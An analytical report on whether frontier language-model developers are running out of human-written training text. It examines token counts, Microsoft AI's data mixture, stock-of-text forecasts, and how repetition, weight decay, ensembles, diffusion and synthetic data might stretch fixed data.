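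A more serious problem is that the developers with the most compute don't publish their token counts, so the table could be missing much larger datasets. If Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters and took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it would have processed about 26 trillion tokens if it is fully dense, or about 260 trillion if it uses a tenth of its parameters on each token. Either number could include many repeats, and both depend on an outside estimate of compute and an unchecked statement by Musk about the parameter count. Still, it is quite possible that some closed model has already been trained on well over 50 trillion tokens.

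Dataset growth has slowed among the models with published token counts, but a slowdown is unproven for the rest. The two 2026 models trained on around 17 trillion tokens are weak evidence either way. AliceAI-Foundation, for example, is too small to gain much from more text. It uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it already trains on nearly 6,000 tokens per active parameter, and its main pre-training stage took about half of Chinchilla's compute.

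### What 30 trillion tokens consist of

Token counts also mislead because they don't show how much of the text is new to the model. Microsoft AI published an unusually full breakdown for MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1:

| Source | Average epochs | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.28 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% |
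| Code | 2.22 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% |
| Science and engineering | 2.17 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% |
| Books and journals | 1.65 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Web text | 0.55 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% |
| PDFs | 0.53 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% |
| Multilingual (other) | 0.06 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Total | 1.03 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 100% |

Microsoft AI went through its code more than twice and its mathematics more than five times in training, but left out almost half of its web text and nearly all of its general multilingual text. The bottom row therefore doesn't mean that the model read everything once. The model saw at most 16.9 trillion different tokens, and the other 13 trillion or so were repeats. The team didn't use at least 12 trillion tokens that it had collected and cleaned.

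Code makes up more than half of the training tokens. The rest, which includes all of the prose, scientific writing and mathematics, contains at most 9.5 trillion different tokens, which is surprisingly few for a trillion-parameter model in 2026.

The team was short of particular kinds of text. It chose the mixture by training thousands of small models on different mixtures and measuring how well they predicted held-out text in subjects such as coding and physics. Adding general web text made little difference to predictions of graduate-level physics text, while adding PDFs and mathematical web pages helped. The best mixture therefore repeated the valuable sources several times and used only part of the rest. To avoid overfitting, the team limited each dataset to eight repetitions.

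Developers could soon reach that cap. Scaling the same mixture up to 50 trillion tokens would mean 8.8 passes over the mathematics data, so a developer would have to find more of it or change the mixture. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI trained the model family that includes MAI-Base-2 over multiple epochs, so MAI-Base-2's 50 trillion tokens also include repeats. If its corpus were the same size as MAI-Base-1's, 50 trillion tokens would be 1.7 passes on average, and the whole increase from 30 trillion would have come from repetition. The corpus may well have grown, but the higher token count isn't evidence that it did.

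How much text counts as unique depends on how a developer defines a duplicate. Microsoft AI first removes exact copies, then documents that are about 80 percent similar, then pages that a site has generated from one template, and then documents that say much the same thing in different words. A developer who stopped after the first step would report a much bigger corpus from the same web pages. The format of the text also affects the corpus's size. Microsoft AI trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the plain text, because conversion sometimes loses important details.

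An earlier experiment suggests that near-duplicates can make small-scale tests misleading. The team trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. Small-scale tests had predicted that the one with a science-rich blend would be better at science. It was ahead early in training, but the other model, whose blend was half code, overtook it midway. The researchers traced the reversal to two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-copies and little variety. These made up 11.8 percent of the science-rich blend and 0.3 percent of the other. They think the two sources helped small models, which can't absorb much, and became less useful as the model grew. This is one comparison with a plausible explanation, but it suggests that the same stock of tokens can be less useful to a larger model.

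The table lists 0.37 trillion for GPT-3, which is more than the roughly 0.3 trillion tokens that OpenAI trained it on. It lists 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 13 trillion for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, by applying the Chinchilla ratio to an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 13 trillion would raise the growth rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

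### How much text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of public human text by starting with the pages that Google indexes and working down to what a developer could use:

| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
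| Raw tokens | 510 trillion | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share worth training on | about 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeating the text | about 4-fold | 3-fold to 5-fold |
| Usable tokens | about 400 trillion | |

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives about 440 trillion. The paper's figure of 510 trillion is higher because it comes from a simulation over the full ranges, and the range for the number of pages extends much further above the central value than below it. The number of pages is by far the least certain input, with a twelvefold range. The amount of text on an average page is known to within about 15 percent, from samples in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

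Villalobos and colleagues used filtering experiments to estimate how much of the text is worth training on. In one experiment they cite, ordinary filters cut raw Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, and the best model came from discarding half of what remained. Training on the discarded half was no better than repeating the half that was kept. Other filters removed less text, so they estimated a range of 10 to 40 percent.

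The last step allows for training on the same text several times, which helps, but less than training on new text. The research they rely on put the maximum gain between 3-fold and 15-fold. They lowered the top of that range to 5-fold because a 15-fold gain would take an impractical number of passes through the text.

Their figure of 400 trillion is easy to misread because it is the number of new tokens that would be as useful as the whole stock repeated several times. The number of different tokens worth training on is only about 100 trillion, with a range of roughly 50 to 200 trillion from the filtering step alone. The most widely quoted result from this work, 300 trillion with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, also allows for repetition.

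As a check, the researchers used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and 3,100 trillion since the internet began. Most of this text is outside Google's index, on social networks and other closed sites. The check supports the estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web only by showing that it is smaller than the total, as it must be.

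### When would it run out?

The forecast compares this stock with two projections of how much text the largest run will use. One simply extends past growth:

D = 10 trillion × 2.4^(years since 2024)

The other starts from a forecast of training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, and putting that into the rule of six gives

D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues give the two projections equal weight. Their median date for using the full stock in a single run is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The first formula alone gives nearly the same date, since 10 trillion tokens grow to 400 trillion in 4.2 years. By the second formula, a run on the full stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

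The forecast date depends little on the size of the stock. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, finding twice as much text delays the date it runs out by less than ten months. This is why the forecast window is only six years wide, even though the estimate of the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten. The growth rate of demand affects the date much more than the number of web pages does.

Growth has been slower than they assumed. Their first formula would put the largest dataset at about 90 trillion tokens by late 2026, nearly twice MAI-Base-2's 50 trillion. Starting from 50 trillion in October 2026, the dates would be:

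| Growth per year | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 400 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (the paper's rate) | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 1.6-fold (since April 2024) | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 1.25-fold (since April 2025) | 2029 | 2036 | 2040 |

Based on published counts, the median date has moved from 2028 to about 2031, and the earliest dates in the original range now look unlikely. Slower growth also makes the size of the stock matter more, because each doubling of it lasts longer. But developers may have slowed down because the text they wanted was getting scarce, in which case the late dates in the table would be a result of the shortage rather than good news about supply. Microsoft AI's leftover text is evidence against this explanation for ordinary web text and evidence for it in mathematics.

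The same breakdown gives a rough check on the stock itself. Apart from code, Microsoft AI had 21.8 trillion unique tokens after filtering, from Common Crawl, its own web crawler, PDFs, books and journals. The paper puts Common Crawl at 130 trillion raw tokens, so its 20 percent filter would leave 26 trillion. Those two numbers agree well, considering how differently their authors arrived at them. (Epoch AI's data page describes Common Crawl as holding hundreds of trillions of *words*, which would put it at or above the top of the paper's range.)

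The paper, by contrast, reaches 100 trillion different tokens by assuming that developers can collect nearly all of what Google indexes, about four times as much as Common Crawl. Microsoft, which runs its own search engine, ended up with about a fifth of that. Its rules about what to take were strict, so other developers may have more. But if a large company can realistically assemble only about as much as Microsoft AI's 29.2 trillion tokens, even a fourfold gain from repetition would make that corpus equivalent to just 115 trillion tokens or so, and dataset growth of 1.6-fold a year would use it up in 2028.

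### Overtraining and sparse models use text faster

The central forecast by Villalobos and colleagues assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who expect a model to be heavily used train it on many more. The paper also considers a ratio five times as high, which requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. At that ratio, the stock of text would run out a year earlier, when training runs reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

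Practice has gone well past that. MAI-Base-2's 50 trillion tokens come to 625 for each of its 80 billion active parameters, 31 times the Chinchilla ratio. With C = 6ND, the compute at which a run needs D tokens is

C = 6D²/r

where r is the number of tokens per active parameter. Setting D to 400 trillion gives:

| Tokens per active parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Compute that uses the whole stock |
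|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | the paper's overtrained case | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 150 | middle of Microsoft AI's compute-optimal range | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 625 | MAI-Base-2 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

(The paper's own figure for the overtrained case is lower than 1 × 10²⁸ because the stock is a little smaller at the earlier date and the researchers worked with whole distributions.)

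The third row matters most. Sparse models do best with more text per active parameter, so switching to them cut the compute that the stock of human text can support by a factor of about eight, even without deliberate overtraining. If the compute of the largest run grows 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027.

At MAI-Base-2's ratio, the compute limit is three times Grok 4's estimated compute and within the rough range for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training. A developer building a model of that scale at the same ratio could run short of text today. It would then have to activate more parameters per token, repeat the text more, or use the compute for something other than pre-training.

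### Other languages

The estimated stock includes text in every language, so the usable stock is smaller if developers don't want all of it. Microsoft AI had 8.1 trillion unique tokens of general text in languages other than English, as much as its general web text, but used only about 6 percent of them. The 8.1 trillion tokens don't include all of its multilingual text, because the team filed some pages by subject, such as a French page about chemistry under science. Even so, they made up more than a quarter of the corpus, and the team saw almost no use for them.

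The team made this choice because it mainly wanted to improve code, science and mathematics, which left little room in the blend for general text in languages like Polish or Thai. A developer serving Poland or Thailand would choose differently. But for a company that wants better coding and reasoning, such text adds little to the usable stock, and the next trillion tokens of it would probably help much less than the last trillion did.

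### Private text

Closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp hold far more text than the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding a high estimate for the indexed web brings the total to 3,000 trillion, which would delay the date when the text runs out by about a year and a half.

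Developers probably won't get much of the text in private messages. People wrote those messages without expecting a company to train a model on them, so using them would be a grave breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages. And rival companies own different parts of it, so no single training run could use it all.

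Microsoft's conduct fits this. It is well placed to use private writing because it operates Outlook, Teams and LinkedIn. Yet its AI division says that it used no private customer data and no data from Microsoft products in pre-training, except where users had opted in or an agreement covered the use. The company doesn't list its datasets, so we can't tell how much data falls under that exception.

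Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is too expensive for general text. Paying people makes more sense for small amounts of difficult material. Microsoft AI commissions worked solutions to graduate-level problems from outside firms, though it uses them to test its models.

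### Images, video and scientific data

The images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens, and the video to about 1,350 trillion. These are single estimates without error ranges, and they depend on a guess about how many text tokens a picture equals. If each of these tokens were as useful as a token of raw web text, they would roughly quadruple the stock. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would cover about 20 more months of growth. Villalobos and colleagues therefore conclude that images and video can't prevent a shortage.

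How useful non-text data is for language remains an open question. One study found that training on an even mix of text and other data can improve a model's performance on both. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that video could make up for a shortage of mathematical text. The token counts of multimodal models, such as Llama 4's 30 trillion, also can't be compared directly with counts of text alone.

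Scientific instruments produce much more data than the web holds as text. A 2015 forecast that the paper cites put the output of genome sequencing at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. All the plain text on the indexed web, at 250 billion pages of 7,000 bytes each, takes up about 1,750 terabytes. So the shortage is only of data that teaches a model what people want it to know. Nobody has yet established how much training on genomes would improve a language model.

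### Permission and access

The stock estimate counts every page that Google indexes as available for training, but in practice developers need some form of permission to use much of that text. Microsoft AI, for example, says its web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell automated visitors to keep out. It also says it excludes sites on the US government's list of notorious markets for piracy, and that it buys other datasets from outside suppliers after checking who owns them and what rights come with them.

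All of these rules reduce the amount of text developers can take for free. Site owners can edit robots.txt to block future crawls by companies that respect the file, and publishers that could sell licences to their text have a reason to do so. Pages also disappear unintentionally. Villalobos and colleagues collected estimates of "link rot" that range from 2 to 16 percent of links a year, and they estimate that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep adding pages.

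If owners closed off a quarter of the usable stock, it would run out only about four months sooner if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, or seven months sooner at 1.6-fold. Which quarter they closed off would matter more. Microsoft AI left almost half of its ordinary web text unused, so it could lose many ordinary sites with little effect. It repeated its books, science, code and mathematics in training, so losing any of those would affect its training immediately. The owners of books and journals are also among those most able to charge for their text. Licensing could therefore make the most useful text expensive well before the total runs low, which would favour the richest developers.

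### Pages that models wrote

Language models are also adding text to the web. In early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is equal to 9 to 25 percent of everything people uploaded to the internet that year. Most of the models' text stayed in private conversations. Output has surely risen since, but it is much harder to say how much of it ends up on the web.

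Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by up to 10 percent a year, but if models now write most new pages, the stock of human text is hardly growing. This would change the date when the stock runs out by a few months at most, because even 10 percent annual growth would have added only 27 percent in the two and a half years to late 2026.

The larger difficulty is separating human text from AI-written text. Microsoft AI chose not to pre-train on synthetic text and tried to remove AI-written pages from everything it collected. It used language models to help extract text from difficult sites, but only to keep or delete passages, not to write new ones. The company gives no error rate for removing AI-written pages, and some must have got through.

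Text from before chatbots remains available because archives such as Common Crawl keep old copies of pages. Reliable human writing about recent events and new software is becoming harder to find, and this is the text a model needs most to stay up to date. A developer with plenty of old text may still have to pay for new text. The alternative is to stop treating machine-written text as a contaminant and generate it deliberately, as Arcee did for part of Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens.

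## How much can extra compute gain from the same data?

The simplest way for a developer that runs short of new text to use more compute is to train on the text it has again. A few passes help nearly as much as the same amount of new text, which allows training compute to rise about 15-fold. Other methods have gained much more from the same text in small experiments, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

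### A limit that model size can't remove

In the Chinchilla equation, the loss from limited data is B/D^β. If the dataset size D is fixed, this term stays the same however large the model grows. The 2022 essay *Chinchilla's Wild Implications* applied the equation to Gopher, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published. Gopher's limited size added 0.052 to its loss, and its limited data added 0.251. Training an infinitely large model on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would remove only the 0.052, giving a loss of 1.941, still slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

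Two later fits change that result. One is the corrected version by Besiroglu and colleagues. The other comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who fitted the equation to runs on C4, a public collection of web text:

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

| Constants | Gopher's size term | Gopher's data term | Infinite model on Gopher's data | Chinchilla |
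|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.941 | 1.937 |
| Corrected (2024) | 0.050 | 0.131 | 1.951 | 1.976 |
| C4 (2023) | 0.047 | 0.132 | 2.002 | 2.024 |

Losses in the C4 row are for different text, so they can only be compared with each other. Both later fits cut the data term by nearly half, and under them the infinite model beats Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on Gopher's data, using about seven times Chinchilla's compute.

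The equation probably overestimates how well huge models do with little text, though. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, it predicts the same gain from growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters whether the dataset holds a billion tokens or a single one. In their version, extra parameters lose value once a model is too big for its data. An infinite model trained on 300 billion tokens is then worth less than an ordinary one with 100 billion parameters, and its loss is 2.07, which is again worse than Chinchilla's. Gopher is therefore a good example of the fixed-data limit, but whether size alone could have made up for the missing text depends on which equation one trusts.

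### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues also worked out a law for repetition. They assume that each time a model sees a token, it learns a little less from it than the time before, and that the value shrinks by the same fraction each time. Adding up all the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* was estimated at 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

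Take 20 trillion unique tokens and four passes, so that R is 3. Then e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and the repeats are worth 15.4 × 0.177 = 2.73 times the original text. The whole run is worth 74.5 trillion fresh tokens, against 80 trillion processed. More passes give:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.030 |
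| 2 | 40 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.024 |
| 4 | 80 trillion | 75 trillion | 0.019 |
| 8 | 160 trillion | 132 trillion | 0.015 |
| 16 | 320 trillion | 212 trillion | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 328 trillion | 0.011 |

Repeating a dataset can be worth at most U × (1 + R*) of unique text, where U is the amount of unique text in the dataset and R* is 15.4. That is 16.4 times the original amount. Compared with one pass, four passes remove more than a third of the loss caused by limited data, and endless repetition removes less than two thirds.

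Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained on text worth 75 trillion tokens would be nearly four times as large as one trained on 20 trillion. With more data and a larger model, training compute could rise about 15-fold in all, which is about 20 months of growth at 5-fold a year.

The law comes from more than 400 small training runs, using models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens. The most useful comparison is between two of the largest models. One trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. The other trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) was only 0.5 percent higher. Each took about 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 4,000 times as much compute and had about 350 times as much text as the model that repeated its data.

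The law is too optimistic when the number of passes is high. The researchers fitted it without the runs they had identified as getting worse with extra passes or parameters, because their formula allows the value of these additions to level off but never fall. In practice, loss rose midway through training for some models trained for 44 passes. The 328 trillion in the table is therefore a ceiling that ordinary training would probably not reach.

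### The right number of passes

A follow-up, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), helps explain why studies of repetition have reached such different answers. Chai and Xiong trained models of up to 2 billion parameters and compared each run on repeated text with one pass over the same text and with one pass over enough fresh text to use the same compute.

When every model had the same billion unique tokens, bigger models got less out of repetition. The best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. But when unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at around four on web text. The extra loss from repeating, compared with fresh text, closely followed

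ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

measured in bits per byte of text. So the cost depends on how much unique text there is for each parameter, and doubling both leaves it unchanged.

By this measure, large dense models are fairly well supplied with data. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has about 38 unique tokens per parameter, whereas the 2-billion-parameter model had only half a token, so the small model's limit of four passes doesn't apply to frontier models. Chai and Xiong also found that overtrained models tolerate more repetition. Repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes at 300.

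The gain from extra compute is harder to estimate for mixtures of experts, because it isn't clear whether active or total parameters matter here. Kimi K2 processed 475 training tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter. In a small experiment in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary language models on a billion tokens for 96 passes. A mixture of experts with 8 billion total and 1 billion active parameters did worse than dense models with either 1 billion or 8 billion. Frontier developers are unlikely to use anywhere near 96 passes, but the result is still a concern because the industry has mostly moved to sparse models like this one.

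The gain from repeating data also depends on the kind of text. In Chai and Xiong's tests with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 passes over web text still gave better results than one, but 12 passes over code gave worse results than one for every model. Code is more predictable than prose, and more predictable sources degraded faster with repetition. This is a problem because code is among the sources that developers most want to repeat.

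The order of the training data can hurt performance even more. Models that repeated each chunk of text many times before moving to the next ended up as much as 0.46 bits per byte worse than models that saw the same chunks once per pass. Shuffling the chunks within each pass made almost no difference.

Their results also suggest that plain repetition eventually stops helping. With a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 passes. This took about 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run, and within the range they studied, any further compute made the model worse. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues benefited from much more extra compute, reaching their lowest loss at about 7,000 times the compute of the single-pass optimum.

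The gap exists partly because Chai and Xiong's estimate leaves out very large models trained on few tokens. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, a standard guard against memorising the training text. A developer's training method can matter as much as the number of times it repeats the data.

### Better training with unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with fixed data and unlimited compute. Using 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount, they first tried the usual approach of more passes over the data and more parameters. Both eventually made the models worse. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

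The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so the model has a harder time memorising quirks of particular passages. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43 (with N in billions)

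Extra parameters seem to lose value on scarce data partly because developers train large models with too little weight decay, which is relevant to the argument about Gopher.

The group then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group of models is called an *ensemble*. Its members start from different random values and see the text in different orders, so they probably pick up different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The lowest losses were:

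| Method | Loss | Data saved, compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best tuned | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not given |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

Every result below the first row is an extrapolation to infinity. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the data.

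An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that compute. The group had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. Even when the generated text came from a single model, a new model of the same size trained on it did better than the first, provided the training data also included the real text.

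In a more practical test, the researchers continued training Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The paper calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that overstates the ensemble's advantage. About four of the ten points gained over the ordinary 4-billion-token result came from using a smaller batch size, and the 73-billion-token model didn't get that improvement. Stronger weight decay didn't help in this test.

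These gains take far more compute. If each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models went through the text 16 times, as the group's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. That is roughly 10,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ or so needed for a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, training on Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4.

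A frontier developer could use stronger weight decay or a two-model ensemble without that much extra compute, but it is uncertain whether either would help as much. The group repeated its experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same fivefold saving, but frontier datasets are around 10,000 times larger. Frontier models also train on far more text per parameter than these models did, so there is less overfitting for weight decay to prevent.

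### Diffusion models with scarce data

A standard language model is *autoregressive*, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked *diffusion* model learns from the same text by filling in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides. The share of tokens hidden is random, anywhere from almost none to all. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

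The gaps change on each pass, so the model gets a new exercise from the same passage. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, tested whether this makes repetition more useful. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes.

On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Fitting Muennighoff's law to both kinds gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models. The autoregressive value is twice the original estimate, so the constant isn't universal. The diffusion models learned much more slowly at first. At the model size and compute budget that suit a single pass, their loss was 10.65, compared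 with 7.07 for the autoregressive models.

Ni and colleagues found the same crossover in larger models. With a billion unique tokens and 96 passes, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters beat autoregressive models of every size up to 8 billion. After 480 passes, it scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 41 percent for the autoregressive model. It scored 33 percent on MMLU, which is less impressive because guessing would give 25 percent.

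The largest test used 10 billion tokens of Python code, a realistic amount for one programming language. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models each trained on this data for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model eventually scored higher on code-writing benchmarks.

The main objection to these comparisons is that their autoregressive models had poor defences against overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, which Kim's group found far too weak. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied these defences while training models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. One method they tried was *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's internal signals at each training step.

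| Model | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

The autoregressive model beat the diffusion model with either change. Hiding random input tokens from an autoregressive model also gave it nearly the same scores as diffusion, so Gao and colleagues think most of the benefit comes from this noise.

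Researchers who favour diffusion had tried some of these fixes and reached the opposite conclusion. Prabhudesai's group applied dropout only to attention, where Gao's group also found little benefit, and at rates of 25 percent or more. Ni and colleagues tested dropout more broadly, starting at 10 percent, and their diffusion model still did better. Ni's group had one unique token per parameter while Gao's group had five, which may explain the disagreement, because diffusion's advantage grows as text gets scarcer. Gao's group also stopped at 120 passes, when a diffusion model may still be able to improve a lot. On this evidence, diffusion's advantage is probably smaller than the early papers suggested and may be limited to very scarce data.

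Frontier developers' data is not very scarce. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which diffusion overtakes autoregressive training grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. Extending their formula to 20 trillion unique tokens gives about 10³¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times Grok 4's estimated compute. But the formula is based on at most 100 million tokens, plus one check at 500 million, so 20 trillion is much too far outside its range for the result to be taken literally. The formula already fails for the Python models. It gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the crossover came before the run had used 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, though that comparison used benchmarks and models of equal size.

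Still, diffusion is a more plausible choice for a rare language or a specialised field than for the web as a whole. It would also be expensive to serve. Ni and colleagues calculate that generating text with as many steps as tokens takes between 16 and 4,700 times as much arithmetic as with an autoregressive model, depending on length, although chips can do much of it in parallel.

### Reusing layers

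A developer can also raise compute while keeping both parameters and training tokens exactly the same. A language model is a stack of layers, and each token normally passes through the stack once. A *looped* model sends it through the same layers several times. The Universal Transformer, a design from 2018, is an early example. If every layer runs k times, the rule of six becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × D × k

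A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B that looped through its layers four times would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Looping gives the model more steps to process each token but no more room to store facts. Experiments with sparse models suggest that knowledge depends mostly on total parameters and reasoning mostly on computation. If so, looping should help more with reasoning than with recall.

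Ni's repetition experiments offer some indirect support. With 8 billion total parameters and a billion unique tokens, an autoregressive model that used all its parameters on every token did better than one that used an eighth of them. Since total parameters and data were the same, the extra computation per token helped. But the denser model applied different parameters at each step, while a looped model would reuse the same ones, so the gain from looping could well be smaller.

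Looping also multiplies the compute needed for every token the model later processes or generates by the same factor k. The looped model's parameters take up no extra memory, so looping suits a developer whose servers are short of memory but have spare compute. For a popular model, the extra compute needed to serve users would be a strong reason to use few loops, or to loop only on hard problems.

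### What developers use at full scale

Repetition is the only one of these methods that developers are known to rely on in large runs. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model from 2022, trained for 4.25 passes over its data. Its developers reported that validation loss fell for four passes, and they stopped training when the model first showed signs of overfitting, at the start of the fifth. Microsoft AI's data table shows that it repeats its scarcest sources several times. Neither case has a matching run on fresh text, so they show that moderate repetition is workable at scale, but not how much performance is lost compared with using fresh text.

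A related method randomly varies how each sentence is split into tokens, so the model gets slightly different input on each pass. Chai and Xiong note that the makers of ERNIE 5.0, a large model released in 2026, used this to reduce overfitting. In Chai and Xiong's own small tests, the method made models worse at up to four passes and helped only from eight. At 16 passes, it removed about three quarters of the damage that repetition had done since the fourth pass.

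Commercial developers also commonly use distillation, but normally with a single larger model as the teacher. Training many models on the same text and merging what they learned is still a research method, as is the very strong weight decay used with it.

Companies sell diffusion language models, mainly because they can produce many tokens at once and so respond quickly. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a similar use of diffusion in a family of open autoregressive models with up to 375 billion parameters. For two of the smaller models, the team released diffusion add-ons that speed up text generation by as much as 2.2 times. To get more training text, the team had models write about 10 trillion tokens.

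## Can models write their own training data?

Some developers already use models to generate a large part of their pre-training text. In the best controlled test so far, adding such text to a small stock of human writing was as useful as expanding that stock to 1.8 times its size. Similar gains are much less certain for the largest models.

### Where new information could come from

Developers make three main kinds of synthetic text. In *rewording*, a model rewrites a human document, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. The facts come from the original, apart from any that the model adds from its own knowledge or gets wrong. Clearer or more varied wording can still help a model trained on it, because models often fail to learn a fact that appears in only one form in their training data.

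A model can also write *from scratch*, producing a textbook chapter or a story from a short prompt. The information comes from the model's parameters, and so from its own training data. A weaker model can learn a lot from text that a stronger one writes this way, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to generate such text.

The knowledge a model adds when it writes training data may matter less than one would expect. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that models trained on simple summaries of web pages did about as well as models trained on Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from scratch. Much of the benefit of model-written data may therefore come from packing information more densely.

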